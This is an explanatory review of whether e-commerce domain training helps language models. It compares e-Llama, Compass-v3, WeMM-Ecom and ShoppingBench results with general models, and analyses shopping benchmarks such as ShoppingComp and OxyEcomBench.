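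The researchers wrote five shopping tests. In one, the model has to complete a listing, for example by giving the age rating of the video game Dark Souls III. In another, it has to recognise that a Louis Vuitton bag sold for $816 rather than $81.60, $204 or $1,632. They chose the number of worked examples in the prompt by testing an untuned Llama 3 model, which made the comparison fairer to that baseline.

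| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a product's attribute | 36.5 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 59.2 |
| Find the listing with the right attributes | 61.8 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 79.5 |
| Find the true selling price | 50.1 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 65.7 |
| Name an attribute's most common values | 27.4 | 37.8 | 35.2 | 49.9 |
| Choose the most common value from four | 55.3 | 67.4 | 61.9 | 71.5 |
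| Shopping tests in four other languages | 35.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| General language understanding, English | 71.8 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| Harder general tests, English | 17.2 | 12.6 | 29.7 | 28.7 |

Training on shopping data raised the smaller model's scores on the five English shopping tests by 12.7 points on average and the larger model's by 12.1. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the untuned 70-billion-parameter model on every shopping measure, though by only 0.3 points on prices. If a shop's work looks like these tests, tuning a small model helps more than switching to an untuned one nearly nine times its size.

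However, the tests match the training data unusually closely. eBay's researchers wrote them around the same kind of listing that made up most of the shopping text, so the scores measure how well the models learned eBay's catalogue and conventions. The team also left instruction tuning for later work, so these are still base models, and the 12-point gain on completing listings may shrink or grow once a developer turns one into an assistant.

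Before the full run, Herold and colleagues varied the amount and mixture of training text for Llama 3.0, an older 8-billion-parameter model, and found that most of the benefit came early.

| Training text | Shopping tests | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 44.1 |
| 30 billion tokens, 10% shopping | 55.6 | 43.2 |
| 30 billion tokens, 50% shopping | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| 30 billion tokens, 75% shopping | 57.6 | 43.2 |
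| 1 trillion tokens, 50% shopping | 59.9 | 42.0 |

Training on three billion tokens of shopping text (10% of 30 billion) produced more than two-thirds of the gain from the full trillion. At an equal mixture, 33 times as much text raised shopping scores by 2.4 points and lowered general test scores by 1.3. Doll and colleagues had seen a similar early gain in German medicine. The larger e-Llama model kept improving on shopping throughout the full run, while the smaller one levelled off after about a fifth of it.

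Researchers often track such training by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average next-word loss. A perplexity of 7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Continued pretraining lowered the older model's perplexity on shopping text from 7.28 to 2.03. *RexBERT* reports that an encoder's perplexity fell from 6.04 to 3.99, measured on hidden words rather than next words. But perplexity is not a reliable substitute for a task score. When the eBay team made parameter updates ten times as large, perplexity on shopping text was slightly better, at 2.01, but the score on the shopping tests was worse, at 58.6 instead of 59.9.

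### Keeping the general ability

Domain training can damage general abilities because the same parameters store a model's knowledge of products and its ability to solve mathematics problems. Researchers call severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The smaller e-Llama model lost more than a quarter of its score on the harder English tests, which include graduate-level science questions and multi-step puzzles. The larger model lost only a point. Herold and colleagues suspect that its size, and perhaps the smaller updates they used for it, let it learn the new material while losing less of its general ability.

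The learning rate, which controls the size of the training updates, strongly affected the results in trials on Llama 3.0. At the rate used in the original pretraining, the general score fell from 44.1 to 40.5, and at ten times that rate it fell to 34.5. Shopping scores also suffered, so a poorly chosen rate can hurt both. The team settled on a tenth of the original rate.

Herold and colleagues also tried merging, which combines two finished models without training them any further. Each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average,

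θ = αθ_shop + (1 − α)θ_base

where θ_shop is the parameter's value in the tuned model, θ_base its value in the original, and α a number between 0 and 1. As α rose, the smaller model's shopping score went up and its general score went down, both in nearly a straight line. With α at one half, a straight line would give 52.6 on the English shopping tests, between 46.2 and 58.9, and 14.9 on the harder general tests, between 17.2 and 12.6. Merging thus lets a shop choose its compromise precisely and cheaply, but half of the lost general ability costs about half of the shopping gain.

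Later projects have tried to avoid the compromise. *WeMM-Ecom* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes shopping models that Tencent built for its WeChat app from Qwen3.5, a family of general models that handle images and text. Tencent included general material throughout training, merged each shopping model in equal parts with the finished Qwen3.5 model, and then trained the result further by reinforcement learning. Averaged over 64 general tests, all five models scored higher than the Qwen3.5 model of the same size.

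They also used on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model acts as a teacher. The model in training writes an answer, and for each token the software calculates

a = log p_teacher − log p_student

from the probabilities that the two models give to that token. A positive value means that the teacher rates the token more highly than the student did, and training then makes it more likely. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026) uses the same technique for repair. Its developers first train a general model on products and customer behaviour, and then make the original general model the teacher, so that the shopping model relearns what it has lost.

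These methods reduce forgetting, but they take effort and extra training, and the general score still needs checking each time. *SIA* (2026), a paper on large-scale shopping search, describes balancing domain depth with general breadth as still difficult at industrial scale, and criticises eCeLLM for not addressing the loss of general ability.

### Compass-v3 against GPT-4.1

Shopee took the most expensive route and pretrained its own model, *Compass-v3*. The model has 245 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, with a larger share of shopping text and Southeast Asian languages than usual. According to *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026), pretraining from scratch allows the closest fit to a domain but is extremely costly and needs huge amounts of data. This approach also leaves no version of the model without the shopping data to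 compare with. Shopee compared *Compass-v3* with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the two models were built separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shopping data.

| Test | Compass-v3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shopee's own shopping test | 86.6 | 82.0 |
| ECInstruct | 49.5 | 45.6 |
| Shopping MMLU | 85.1 | 86.7 |
| General tests in English | 74.2 | 79.1 |
| General tests in six other languages | 86.8 | 91.4 |

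These are the labels in Shopee's table. The accompanying text swaps ECInstruct and Shopping MMLU, but other studies confirm that the table is right. On ECInstruct, Peng and colleagues found that five general models averaged between 40 and 57, while eCeLLM-L, which was trained for those tasks, averaged 71. If Shopee's text were correct, GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, would have scored 79.8 on ECInstruct without such training. On Shopping MMLU, Xie and colleagues measured between 76 and 78 for five large general models in 2026, which is far closer to the table's scores in the eighties than to the text's scores in the forties.

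After the correction, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are both ahead of Compass-v3 on Shopping MMLU, although Shopee's text presents Compass-v3 as the best. Compass-v3 did lead on ECInstruct and on Shopee's own test, where it beat GPT-4.1 on 12 of the 16 tasks. Its widest margin, 74.0 to 58.4, was in matching queries to products, which was one of the three largest subjects in the shopping instructions for the previous version, according to the *Compass-V2 Technical Report* (2025). GPT-4.1 was better at generating product information, by 90.7 to 79.1.

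The choice of questions probably helped Compass-v3, since most of them came from Shopee's business, as did much of the instruction data. Having GPT-4.1 grade the open-ended answers probably didn't help it. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the in-house test of Compass-v3's successor, which again uses Shopee's business scenarios with GPT-4.1 as judge.

### A small model trained on GPT-4.1's work

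Domain training can also teach a model to carry out tasks using a shop's software. *ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a simulated shop with more than 2.5 million real products from Lazada, an online retailer in Southeast Asia. The model searches the shop, reads product details, calculates discounts, looks things up on the web and then recommends products. It succeeds only if its choice matches every condition in the customer's request, including price range and attributes.

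The Alibaba researchers had GPT-4.1 attempt 2,410 requests and kept its successful attempts. They split these into 5,552 steps and trained Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, to imitate each step. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the same tool and settings as the recorded attempt. The imitation training took about two hours and the reinforcement learning about nine, on one machine with eight GPUs. The test used 900 other requests.

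| Request | Qwen3-4B | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a product by its attributes | 36.4 | 55.6 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| Work out a fact, then find the product | 18.7 | 52.7 | 46.7 | 62.0 |
| Find a seller that stocks several products | 8.8 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 46.4 |
| Apply a coupon and keep to a budget | 8.4 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 30.4 |
| All requests | 18.0 | 43.6 | 48.7 | 48.2 |

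The tuned and untuned versions are the same model tested on the same requests, so the 30.7-point gain can be attributed to the training. Qwen3-235B is almost 60 times as large but scored only 32.3 without the training, so size did not make up for its absence. The tuned model effectively tied with GPT-4.1, leading by half a point, or about five requests in 900.

The small model still scored 15 points below GPT-4.1 on requests that required working out a fact first, such as one for a textbook on the subject that the mathematician Kunihiko Kodaira studied at university. Reinforcement learning made the small model worse at these requests, perhaps because imitating tool calls doesn't supply the knowledge needed to judge search results. GPT-4.1's score on them fell from 62 to 50 without web search, so some of the knowledge it used came from the web.

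GPT-4.1 also generated the customers' requests for both training and testing from the same kinds of product data, so the tuned model was trained on requests worded and structured like those in the test. Real customers write differently, and Wang and colleagues did not test the model on another shop or shopping benchmark. The study shows that a small model can learn a well-defined task in half a day, but not how well that skill would transfer to other tasks.

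### When a newer general model arrives

A shop that trains a model on its own data may find a year later that a newer general model does better. Training on shopping data raised eCeLLM-L, which was built on a general model from 2023, to 57.6 on Shopping MMLU, but the newer Qwen1.5-14B scored 59.6 with no shopping training. On this view, domain training gives a temporary advantage, costs money and ties the shop to an ageing model.

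Defenders of domain training answer that the shop can train the newer model instead. Qwen1.5-14B had not been trained on ECInstruct in that comparison, so its result counts only against the older tuned model. Domain training has continued to produce gains with each generation since, on Llama 3.1 at eBay and on Qwen3 at Alibaba. The computing needed to repeat it ranges from 11 hours on eight GPUs for the ShoppingBench model to a run on 480 more powerful GPUs for e-Llama.

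The most recent evidence is from November 2026, when Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 at five sizes, from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, and compared each with the untuned version on 28 shopping tests. The tuned version scored higher at every size, whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Without written reasoning, the gain was 15.5 points for the smallest model, 12.3 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 6.4 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

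The gains shrank as the untuned models became stronger, which fits the idea that general progress gradually makes domain training less valuable. However, e-Llama's gains were about the same at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller WeMM-Ecom models also learned from a larger tuned one, which may have inflated their gains.

The largest model was also compared with newer general models that have 5 to 22 times as many parameters. Each general model appears in whichever mode scored higher, with or without written reasoning. The table separates Tencent's 23 in-house tests from the five public ones.

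| Model | Billions of parameters | All 28 tests | Tencent's own 23 | Five public tests | Shopping MMLU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMM-Ecom | 35 | 74.4 | 77.7 | 58.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 78.0 |
| HY4 | 770 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 76.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 763 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 60.3 | 76.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 310 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 76.3 |

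WeMM-Ecom ranks first overall on Tencent's tests but last on the average of the public ones. It is last on four of the five public tests, including Shopping MMLU, and next to last on the fifth. It is also last on Tencent's test of shopping knowledge, scoring 67.1 while the other models score between 78.9 and 85.2.

WeMM-Ecom's advantage is in tasks whose rules general training doesn't teach. It scored 62.2 on deciding whether two listings are exactly the same variant, while the others scored between 38.7 and 49.3. For example, a two-pack of 250-gram bags of coffee and a single 500-gram bag count as different variants. WeMM-Ecom is also much better at drawing a box around a product or a certification mark in a picture. Without the six tests of this kind, its lead over HY4 shrinks to 0.1 points. Tencent removed duplicate products and images from the test data, so the model hadn't memorised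 the answers, but it had been trained on the same types of task.

This repeats the eCeLLM result with far stronger models. Domain training gives a model an advantage on the tasks it covers, but a larger or newer general model can still be better at everything else. The 35-billion-parameter model is the better choice for a shop that needs variants matched by its own rules, and it is much smaller to run. The general models are better for a shop that wants broad product knowledge.

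Even the paired comparisons in this study don't fully isolate the effect of shopping data. More than half of the 447 billion tokens in the continued pretraining were general material, and a larger Qwen3.5 model served as teacher for the two largest models. These two factors probably explain some of the improvement, especially since the tuned models also did better on general tests.

A decisive experiment would make three copies of a current general model, such as one of the newer rivals in the table. One copy would stay unchanged, one would get more general training, and one would get the same amount of training with shopping data mixed in. The difference in test scores between the last two would measure the value of the shopping data. Repeating the experiment with the previous generation of the same model family would show whether that value is shrinking. The tests would have to come from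 a different company than the training data, and include both tasks the model practised in training and tasks it did not. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 would be a natural pair, but Xie and colleagues trained only Qwen3.5.

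## Customer behaviour and product facts that general training lacks

WeMM-Ecom beat much larger general models on tasks whose rules a shop sets for itself, such as deciding whether two packs of coffee count as the same variant. Much of what a shop's software needs to know is similarly specific to the shop, including which products customers click on and buy after a given search, what the company accepts as a good match, and which products are on sale today with what specifications. Click records are private, and many platforms don't publish their rules for a good match. Specifications are usually public, but they change all the time, and a model may have read about an obscure product once or not at all.

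Customer behaviour is also hard to learn because, as Jin and colleagues point out, most of it never takes the form of text. A customer who looks at two petticoats and buys one rarely writes down why. A general model can read any number of product descriptions without learning how often people who search for one thing buy another.

### What reasoning can supply

A model can work out an answer only if the necessary information is in the question or in its training. If a customer types "crinlin underskirt womens" and then clicks on two crinoline petticoats, the next search is probably "crinoline underskirt womens". A model that reasons well can infer this without shopping data because the clicked products show the correct spelling.

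Taobao and Amazon would judge a blue dress differently as a result for the search "burgundy dress". The Taobao rules published in *RAIR* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) class it as an explicit mismatch, and therefore as irrelevant. *PRECISE* (2026) reproduces the instructions that Amazon gives a language model for the same kind of judgement. Under those, a product is relevant if it meets some but not all of the customer's criteria, as a blue dress does. Neither rule is wrong, so a model can't work out which one to apply by reasoning better about dresses.

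Liu and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's failure on shopping questions comes from missing knowledge. They put each multiple-choice question to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model five times, with some randomness in the answers. The model was right all five times on 35% of the questions, right at least once on another 23%, and never right on 42%. They think the middle group tests knowledge that the model encountered in pretraining but recalls unreliably, so fine-tuning or examples in the prompt could bring it out. The questions the model never got right would need new data or a larger model.

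The shares depend on how much randomness the researchers allowed, with the "never right" group ranging from 32% to 52% across the settings they tried. They chose their setting partly because it made the share of questions answered correctly at least once match the instruction-tuned model's accuracy, so that match is not independent support for the method. The questions also had only four options, so some correct answers were lucky guesses. Even so, better prompting seems unable to fix a large part of this small model's errors.

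More reasoning before answering doesn't always improve a model's accuracy. In *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled product attributes with 59.9% accuracy. When it could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning first, it scored 59.8%.

### Small models trained on a shop's own labels

If the missing information is in a shop's records, a small model trained on those records might beat a much stronger general one. In 2024 this was often true. Jin and colleagues compared the three closed models in their study with older models built for a single task:

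| Task | Task-specific model | Best of the three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Choose how a product relates to a query | 60.7 | 43.2 |
| Rank products for a query | 88.5 | 84.9 |
| Judge a reviewer's feelings about one aspect of a product | 86.3 | 82.4 |

The first gap is by far the largest. In that task, the model must classify a product as exactly what the customer searched for, a substitute, something that goes with it, or irrelevant. The small model had come second on this task in a 2022 contest run by Amazon. The lead on reviews is much less certain, because the scores are consistent with a test of 102 questions, on which the lead would be four answers.

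Peng and colleagues found something similar with more tasks. GPT-4 Turbo trailed the best specialised model on seven of their ten. The widest gap was in predicting how two products are related, where it scored 32.6 against 58.8. It won on ranking, and one task had no specialised model for comparison.

The other task on which GPT-4 Turbo scored highest was predicting a customer's next product, with 38.7 against 26.5 for the best specialised recommender. This is surprising, because general training should lack data on purchases. The likely explanation is that the recommenders had only about 10,000 training examples, which gave the advantage to a model that can interpret product titles. GPT-4 Turbo also led, by 19.8 to 8.1, on the product category left out of the training data. A general model may therefore be the better choice for a new shop or a new type of product, but the comparison doesn't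 show that it would beat the system of a large, established retailer, which has far more purchases to learn from.

An eBay study gives a rough idea of how much data a small model needs. In *Investigating LLM Applications in E-Commerce*, Palen-Michel, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, a small encoder that predates today's language models, on samples of different sizes. They compared its micro-F1 scores with those of Mixtral 8x22B, a large general model that they only prompted.

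| Model | Query and product relation | Labelling the parts of a query |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, no examples in the prompt | 57.1 | 14.5 |
| Mixtral, three examples | 53.7 | 48.4 |
| BERT, smallest training sample | 34.8 (5,000 examples) | 53.9 (1,000) |
| BERT, middle sample | 62.8 (10,000) | 58.0 (5,000) |
| BERT, largest sample | 62.9 (50,000) | 60.3 (about 8,000) |

On the first task, prompting the large model worked better than training the small one on 5,000 labelled examples, but worse than training it on 10,000. On the second task, 1,000 examples were enough for the small model to do better. Neither model handled the rarer relations well. On macro-F1, which gives each relation equal weight, the best BERT scored 36.8 and Mixtral prompted without examples scored 19.9.

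In late 2025 Lu and colleagues repeated the relation task from Shopping MMLU. GPT-5 scored 54.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B 57.1, while the best closed model of early 2024 had scored 43.2. The scores in both papers fit a set of about 280 questions, so this is very probably the same test. The small specialised model of 2022 is still ahead at 60.7, but its lead over Qwen3-235B is about ten questions and could be due to chance. In less than two years, general models had closed most of the gap without being trained for this task.

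The advantage is still large where the labels follow a company's own standard. In *K-CARE* (2026), fine-tuning on labelled examples raised a language model's accuracy on a three-level relevance scale from 59.7% to 87.0%. Before fine-tuning, the model was too lenient. Nearly all the products it rejected were bad matches, but it rejected only 39.7% of the bad matches, compared with 90.3% afterwards. A model without information about how strict a shop is would make errors of this kind. Further training by reinforcement learning added only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the labelled examples.

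Labels for the specific task seem to matter more than general familiarity with shopping. The *Alibaba International E-commerce Product Search Competition DILAB Team Technical Report* (2025) describes how a team chose a model to fine-tune for a contest on matching searches to products and categories. The general Qwen2.5-14B did better than eCeLLM, which had already been trained for shopping, though part of the reason may be that eCeLLM was built on older models.

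Some shopping tasks require no information that general models lack. In *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama model with only 1 billion parameters reached 99% accuracy on a narrow task, matching GPT-4.1. Training a small model for such a task can reduce running costs but can hardly improve on the general model's accuracy.

### Finding real products on the open web

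Unlike click records, most product facts are public, so a model with a search tool can look them up. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works, using 145 shopping requests collected by a team at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Language models drafted 55 requests from the specifications of real products, and people then checked them. Experts wrote another 42, and the remaining 48 contain a hidden danger.

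One customer in the benchmark wants a monitor that connects to a PlayStation 5, a gaming PC and a MacBook at once, copes with strong afternoon sun, keeps colours accurate to within 5%, and turns upright on a desk 60 cm deep. Experts turned each request into a rubric, a list of checkable requirements. "A rice cooker for three to four people", for example, becomes a capacity of around 3 litres. The team then gathered candidate products, and annotators checked each one against the rubric and recorded the evidence. For a gaming mouse request, they found 34 candidates, three of which met every requirement. The 35 experts spent more than 1,000 hours on the benchmark, and the 15 annotators spent more than 3,000.

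A model has to name every product that fits. Precision here is the share of its products that are on the verified list, and recall the share of that list that it found. A gentler measure, the Score of Products, gives credit for meeting some of the requirements:

SoP = (1/J) Σⱼ [(1/N) Σₙ cₙⱼ]

where J is the number of recommended products, N the number of requirements, and cₙⱼ is 1 if product j meets requirement n and 0 otherwise. Two more measures concern the written report: whether it identifies the customer's needs, and whether its reasons are correct. On the requests with a hidden danger, an answer passes if it recognises the risk.

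Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to Google Search, does the grading. It agreed with human graders in 81% of judgements on single product requirements and 84% on whole questions. On written reports it agreed on 94.5% of single points but only 75.6% of whole reports, because one wrong point fails a report. Tou and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as judges. GPT-5's Score of Products was 48.7 with Gemini as judge, 49.6 with GPT-5 itself and 36.6 with DeepSeek-V3.2. All three judges ranked the three models they graded in the same order, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first, so the order is more trustworthy than the scores.

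Each model answered with and without tools for searching the web and reading pages. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Precision without search | Precision with search | Recall without search | Recall with search | F1 without search | F1 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.1 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 13.7 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
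| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.2 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 16.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 7.4 | 12.1 | 9.3 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

Human experts reached an F1 of 30.0. GPT-5.2 found about as many of the suitable products as the experts did, but only about one in seven of the products it named was on the verified list. Search mostly raised recall and did much less to help models reject the wrong products.

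The paper also contains a second set of results, apparently older, that doesn't match the first. In the older set, models without search found only 1 to 3% of the suitable products, and GPT-5 with search had an F1 of 11.2, compared with 25.7 for experts. Scores can't be compared across the two sets, but in both, models found few of the suitable products from memory, and search helped.

General progress carried over to this task. GPT-5.2, released about a year after the tested version of GPT-4o, scored about 8 points higher, both with and without search. Search added about 4 points to each model, so GPT-5.2 without search scored higher than GPT-4o with it.

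Two features of the benchmark make the models look worse than they are. The team removed questions that most of the tested agents answered correctly, which lowers every model's score and probably widens the gap between models and experts. F1 also gives no credit for products that nearly meet the requirements. In the older results, GPT-5's recommended products met 50% of the requirements on average and the experts' met 60%, a much narrower gap than in F1.

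The way a model searches matters more than the search engine. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well with Google's own search tool as with the one the team supplied. For the monitor request, it ran one broad query, read one Amazon page and rejected that monitor because its stand was too deep for the desk. GPT-5 searched for particular monitors by name, such as the Acer Predator X32 FP and the Lenovo Legion Y32p-30, and then checked their specifications on the manufacturers' sites. Its general training made this search more productive, because it already knew which monitors were worth looking up.

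The requests with a hidden danger show a different weakness. One customer wants a combined microwave and oven and mentions using stainless-steel baking pans. GPT-5 warned that metal belongs only in the oven and grill modes. ChatGPT's deep research tool, which searches for longer, recommended a microwave without mentioning the danger. GPT-5.2 passed 35% of these requests, GPT-4o 12.5% and human experts 77%. GPT-5 passed 65% in the older results, so the pass rate depends heavily on the set of questions. Current models have surely read that metal is dangerous in a microwave. They have trouble noticing that this matters when the customer has asked about something else, and neither a product search nor a shop's sales data supplies that skill.

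GPT-5.2 is the newest model in the paper, but other benchmarks have tested later models with shopping tools. In *MMShopBench* (2026), which uses real shopping conversations with images, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, and its first choice met the whole request in 64.7% of cases. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), where customers reveal their wishes gradually, Claude Opus 4.6 was right between 46% and 68% of the time, depending on what the customer wanted. These percentages can't be compared with F1 scores, because a high F1 score requires finding every suitable product. They suggest that models can now find one good product more often than not, but are still far from reliable.

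### When search can replace training

Search, or simply a longer prompt, can replace domain training when the missing information exists in writing and the model is able to apply it. Relevance rules are a good test. Lu and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens of Taobao's rules into the prompt and measured how often models correctly separated relevant from irrelevant products:

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
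|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 71.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 69.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 83.9% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.1% | 77.4% |

The models that reason before they answer all did better with the rules, while the ordinary versions in the table did slightly worse. Better general reasoning therefore helps even with a company's private rules, as long as the company writes them down and gives them to the model. But about 74% of the products in the benchmark are relevant, so a model could score that much by accepting everything, which makes the 84.5% score less impressive. On the finer four-level scale, GPT-5's macro-F1 did not improve.

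Written rules also leave room for interpretation, and labelled examples show how a company's staff apply them. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of help in *Learning to Adjudicate*, using search data from Alibaba's international business. The model chose among seven labels, such as "brand mismatch" or "substitute". The added context was a checklist of product attributes, the full relevance guidelines, and a few past searches and clicks for the same query and product.

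| Qwen3-14B | Without added context | With added context |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1% | 64.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 72.8% | 73.5% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 79.1% | 79.6% |

The context raised the untrained model's score by 10 points but the trained models' scores by less than a point, as they had apparently already learned most of that information from about 79,000 labelled pairs. An old, small encoder trained on the same labels scored 74.6%, 10 points higher than the untrained model with all the context.

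More elaborate reasoning didn't make up the difference. Shu and colleagues had three copies of the model examine the attributes, the rules and the click history separately, and a fourth copy weigh their reports. Without training, this arrangement scored 63.7%, no better than a single prompt. Fine-tuning only the fourth copy raised the score to 80.2%.

Qwen3-14B has only 14 billion parameters and is far weaker than the best current models. A stronger model would probably get more out of the rules, as GPT-5 did with Taobao's. The gap between context and training may therefore be smaller for the best models, but Shu and colleagues didn't test one.

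Customer behaviour is the hardest information to look up. A shop can retrieve what people clicked after a popular search and add it to the prompt. A rare search or a new product may have no such record, so the model has to generalise from similar cases, either through training on customer behaviour or by guessing well from the product's description. OxyEcomBench tests newer models on predicting purchases.

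*ShopX* (2026) argues that a customer's wishes lose detail each time a model passes them to another program, so it uses continued pretraining to tie its model to the catalogue rather than leaving everything to search tools. But the catalogue changes, and the model will presumably need regular updates to keep up, whereas a search tool finds a new listing as soon as the shop adds it.

Speed and cost can also determine whether a general model is practical. GPT-5.2 made about 22 tool calls for each ShoppingComp request. A customer who wants help choosing a monitor may be willing to wait for that, but a search page has to rank its products almost instantly. Shu and colleagues considered their arrangement of four copies too expensive to run for each search, so they trained a small encoder to imitate its judgements.

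## Frontier models on shopping tests of 2025 and 2026

*OxyEcomBench*, published by researchers at JD.com in May 2026, argues against transfer more directly than the other recent shopping tests. It has about 6,300 questions in 29 tasks, 19 of which include pictures, and covers the work of sellers and the platform as well as what customers do. For example, models have to find damage in a product photograph, check whether an advertisement shows a product accurately, or reply to a review.

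The researchers ran 20 general models zero-shot. These nine show the pattern:

| Model | All tasks | Products | Quality control | Trade knowledge | Reviews | Personalisation | Customer behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.1 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 48.6 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.9 | 72.9 | 74.3 | 69.5 | 76.2 | 47.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0 | 73.7 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 74.0 |
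| Kimi 2.5 | 67.9 | 74.8 | 70.6 | 69.1 | 68.9 | 49.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.6 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 45.7 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 70.3 | 47.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 66.0 | 56.9 | 67.4 | 69.4 | 47.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.5 | 64.9 | 60.6 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 46.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 52.9 | 58.3 | 41.2 | 66.4 | 57.9 | 40.2 | 61.5 |

The best total is only 69.1. Qwen3-VL-32B, with 32 billion parameters, beats GPT-5.2, and the leader changes from one skill to the next. JD's researchers conclude from these results and the narrow spread of the totals that general competence doesn't carry over cleanly and that models need training on shopping data. But they give no general scores for the 20 models, so readers can't calculate how much the shopping ranking differs from a general one. They also included no model with domain training, so they didn't test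 whether it helps.

### How far the order departs from the general one

Larger models still tend to score higher. The Qwen3.5 models score 52.9 with 2 billion parameters, 61.5 with 9 billion, 64.5 with 27 billion and 68.0 with 397 billion. The exception is a 35-billion version, which scores 62.4, probably because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token. GPT-5.2 scores only 3.3 points higher than the much older GPT-4o.

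Some of the bunching comes from four tasks that add nearly the same amount to every model's total, whatever its general ability. Models average 99.0 on picking out a product's highlights and 96.3 on answering single knowledge questions, but 3.1 and 9.0 on the two tasks of predicting a purchase.

Chance also affects the ranking near the top. A typical task has about 200 questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 3.4 points, and averaging 29 such tasks reduces it to about 0.6. Two models less than about 2 points apart may therefore be equally good, which makes the first five models in the table a tie. The error is larger within a single skill, and Kimi 2.5 leads on products by only 1.1 points, so some of the changes in which model leads from skill to skill are probably due to chance.

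GPT-5.2's place behind Qwen3-VL-32B is harder to dismiss, but the gap shrinks from 2.3 points to 1.1 without one task, answering questions over a long customer-service conversation. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 68.4 on that task, and the other 19 models scored between 14.9 and 31.8. Without it, Qwen3-VL-32B also no longer leads on trade knowledge. The paper doesn't explain why Qwen3-VL-32B did more than twice as well as its newer relatives on this task. Unnamed models drafted some of the reference answers, and Qwen3-VL-32B would have had an advantage if it was one of them, but this is only a guess.

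The market also affects the results. The data comes from a large platform and is in Chinese and English, and JD's researchers say open models often do better on Chinese shopping material. In ShoppingComp, Tou and colleagues found GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the reverse of the order here.

Five of the 20 models can't read pictures, so their totals cover only the ten text tasks. GLM-5.0's score of 99.0 for quality control, for example, comes from a single task, checking addresses. On the ten text tasks, Gemini 3 Pro averages roughly 66 and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, gets 64.0. This is better evidence for JD's view than the full table, because both models did the same tasks and a year of general progress added only about two points. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scores 53.4, so general capability still separates a weak model from a decent one.

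### What a score of 69 or 3 means

JD's researchers did not test people, so the score of 69.1 can't be compared with what a competent employee would get. On some tasks nobody could reach 100. One is predicting a reviewer's star rating from the text, because two customers who write the same words may well give different ratings. The best score on that task was 62.6.

Some answers also depend on the platform's conventions. In one question, a customer's photograph of a pan shows a lid with a black knob, while the seller's pictures show a wooden one. Gemini 3 Pro answered that these were different products, but the answer key treats them as the same. In another, the model classified a lip-repair cream as lip balm, but the key puts it in a category for lip masks and lip serums. A new employee might make both mistakes before reading the platform's rules and avoid them afterwards. The researchers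 wrote the prompts by hand and tested every model without examples, so the scores don't show how much a page of JD's rules would have helped.

Purchase prediction has the lowest scores. The model reads a shopper's profile and long-term history and predicts what the shopper chose. JD's researchers treat the average of 3.1 as a sign of how hard real business decisions are, but they don't state the answer format or what random guessing would score. Guessing would average 50 on yes-or-no questions and 25 on questions with four options, so 3.1 would be far below chance on either.

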